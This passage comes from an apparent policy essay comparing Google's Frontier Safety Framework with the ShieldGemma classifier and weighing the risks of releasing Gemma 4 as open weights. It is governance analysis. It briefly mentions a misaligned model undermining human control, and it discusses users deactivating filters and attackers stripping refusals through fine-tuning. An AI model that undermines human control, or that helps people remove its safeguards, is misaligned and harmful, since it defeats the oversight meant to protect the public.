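The Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", the levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions. Version 3.1 added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for some risks, at which the harm would be significant but not severe. The table compares the Framework's areas of risk with ShieldGemma's policies.

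| Area of risk | The ability that concerns Google | Closest ShieldGemma policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Helping people with low to medium resources cause harm on a severe scale | Dangerous content, which names explosives and terrorism but none of these four |
| Cyber attacks | Giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe harm | None |
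| Harmful manipulation | Systematically changing beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | None |
| AI research and misalignment | Greatly speeding up AI development, or undermining human control | None |

The overlap in the first row is limited. ShieldGemma should flag a plain request for a nerve agent, because the dangerous content policy covers harm to others in general. But a chemist could ask a series of ordinary laboratory questions, none of which breaks the policy. Google's published results for ShieldGemma don't measure how well it handles either case. Google does report separate tests for the hosted Gemini 4 Argon of how well its safeguards cover cyber, chemical and biological misuse and how well they resist attempts to get around them.

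A deployer could write a ShieldGemma policy against malicious code, although Google didn't train the model on one. A policy for the last row is harder to write, because requests to make a training program run faster are routine at thousands of companies, and no wording would reliably identify the dangerous ones from their text.

Google built ShieldGemma for the everyday harms of chatbots, while the Framework covers severe risks and, Google says, complements its other safety practices. This difference isn't a defect in ShieldGemma, but running it doesn't necessarily give a deployer the protections Google applies to the severe risks of its hosted models.

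### What the Framework requires before a release

When a model reaches one of the misuse levels, Google decides before releasing it outside the company whether the risk remaining after "deployment mitigations" is acceptable and whether the security around the weights is adequate. If the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, Google also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the risk assessment.

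Google defines deployment mitigations as "safety measures we implement" to counter the misuse of critical capabilities, or their use by a misaligned model. Its examples are safety training, monitoring inputs and outputs, moderating accounts, finding and patching jailbreaks, checking users' identities, and paying people who report flaws. Apart from safety training, most of these measures require a hosted model.

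The Framework doesn't mention Gemma, ShieldGemma, SynthID Text or the toolkit. On a plain reading, a filter that the pharmacy runs isn't a measure that Google implements. Google could reply that the Framework's list of mitigations only gives examples and that publishing a filter is a measure too. But one of the Framework's criteria is how likely people are to circumvent or deactivate a mitigation, and that likelihood is high for a filter that users have to install themselves.

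Google acknowledges that openly releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". It can still accept a lower level of security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

That exception covers only security. Any release to people outside Google counts as an external deployment under the Framework, so Google would still have to find the remaining misuse risk acceptable. In judging that risk, Google may consider what other public models can already do.

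Google probably hasn't had to make this decision for Gemma 4. The Framework is for models whose general abilities are close to or above those of Google's other models, but Google may also run lighter checks on less capable ones. A model below every threshold needs no special mitigations under the Framework. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* mentions Google's Framework commitments in one sentence and gives no results for any threshold. If Google did place Gemma 4 below every threshold, its case for the release rests on the model's limited abilities, not on whether deployers use ShieldGemma.

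Outsiders can't easily check such a decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, calls the new version an improvement overall but criticises it for relying on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". This criticism matters more for open weights, because Google can't reverse the release if its judgement was wrong.

### Responsibility without enforcement

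One objection to Google's approach is that it gives deployers responsibility without ensuring that they act on it. Google "strongly recommended" the safety classifiers in its toolkit but didn't require them. The terms for the older Gemma models make users and their customers "solely responsible" for what the model writes and how people use it. A company can therefore accept full responsibility under those terms without running a safety filter.

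The title of Nemecek and colleagues' paper, *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, makes a similar point about watermarks. A tool becomes part of a system of control only when someone is required to use it and someone else can check that they do.

The older terms required anyone who passed on a Gemma model, or offered it as a hosted service, to include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable part of their own agreement with users. The pharmacy would have had to pass the rules on to its customers, and Google could have ended the pharmacy's licence if it didn't. Google dropped these obligations with Gemma 4. It presents the change as a benefit, because developers no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

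Requiring every Gemma user to run ShieldGemma would burden projects that have nothing to filter, such as the satellites described earlier, and nobody could enforce the rule on a private laptop. A rule for companies that offer chatbots to the public is more practical, since an inspector can send the chatbot test messages. The EU's marking requirement already applies at this level. The objection is therefore strongest where Google or a government could realistically demand more, and weakest for lone users, since no requirement would be effective for them.

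The benefit of voluntary use also depends on the harm. The school's filter protects its pupils even if no other school has one, but with severe risks, one person misusing an unfiltered copy may be enough to cause the harm. Google makes a similar argument about rival AI companies in the Framework, where it writes that some mitigations lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The same reasoning applies to the people who download Google's models.

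### The added risk of one more open model

Defenders of open models can argue that a release should be compared with the models people can already get, not with perfect control by a host. On this view, if an equally capable model with weak safeguards is already available, publishing another adds little risk, and deployers' tools have little to offset. Google accepts this reasoning in the Framework, where it says the marginal risk of a release is probably low if similarly capable public models have few mitigations.

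Suppose 100 people would use a new Gemma model to write threats. If 90 of them would otherwise have used another open model to the same effect, the release adds ten abusers. If only 60 would have done so, it adds 40. The argument depends on how many would have used another model, which nobody can observe directly.

Some evidence suggests that Gemma 4 had close substitutes when it came out in April 2026. Google shows the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 1451 points on a leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. The larger models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 had 1456 and 1455, and a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had 1450. A Qwen model close to Gemma's size had 1404. Under the leaderboard's rating formula, that 47-point gap means people would prefer Gemma's answer only about 57% of the time.

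But these scores measure which answers people like, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much information they can provide about viruses or software flaws. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma is also much smaller than the large Qwen model, taking up about 16 GB at 4 bits per weight compared with about 200 GB. A person with one good graphics card can run Gemma but not the large Qwen model, so Gemma may add to what people with little equipment can do, even where it adds nothing for a well-funded group.

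The argument can also justify a long series of releases, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Five releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 28% in total. Moonshot decided to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro below a rival's open model on a hacking test, which avoids this problem on that one measure as long as the rival doesn't move ahead in the meantime.

A developer who relies on the argument therefore needs to test what the model could do after an attacker has removed its refusals and trained it for the task. OpenAI made a worst-case estimate of this kind for its open gpt-oss models. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* applies the same estimate to the safety classifiers OpenAI made from those models, because the company had added no biological or cybersecurity data in training. The Gemma team's tests of Gemma 4 without safety filters show how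 the model behaves as released, but not how much it would add to what a determined person could already do with another open model.
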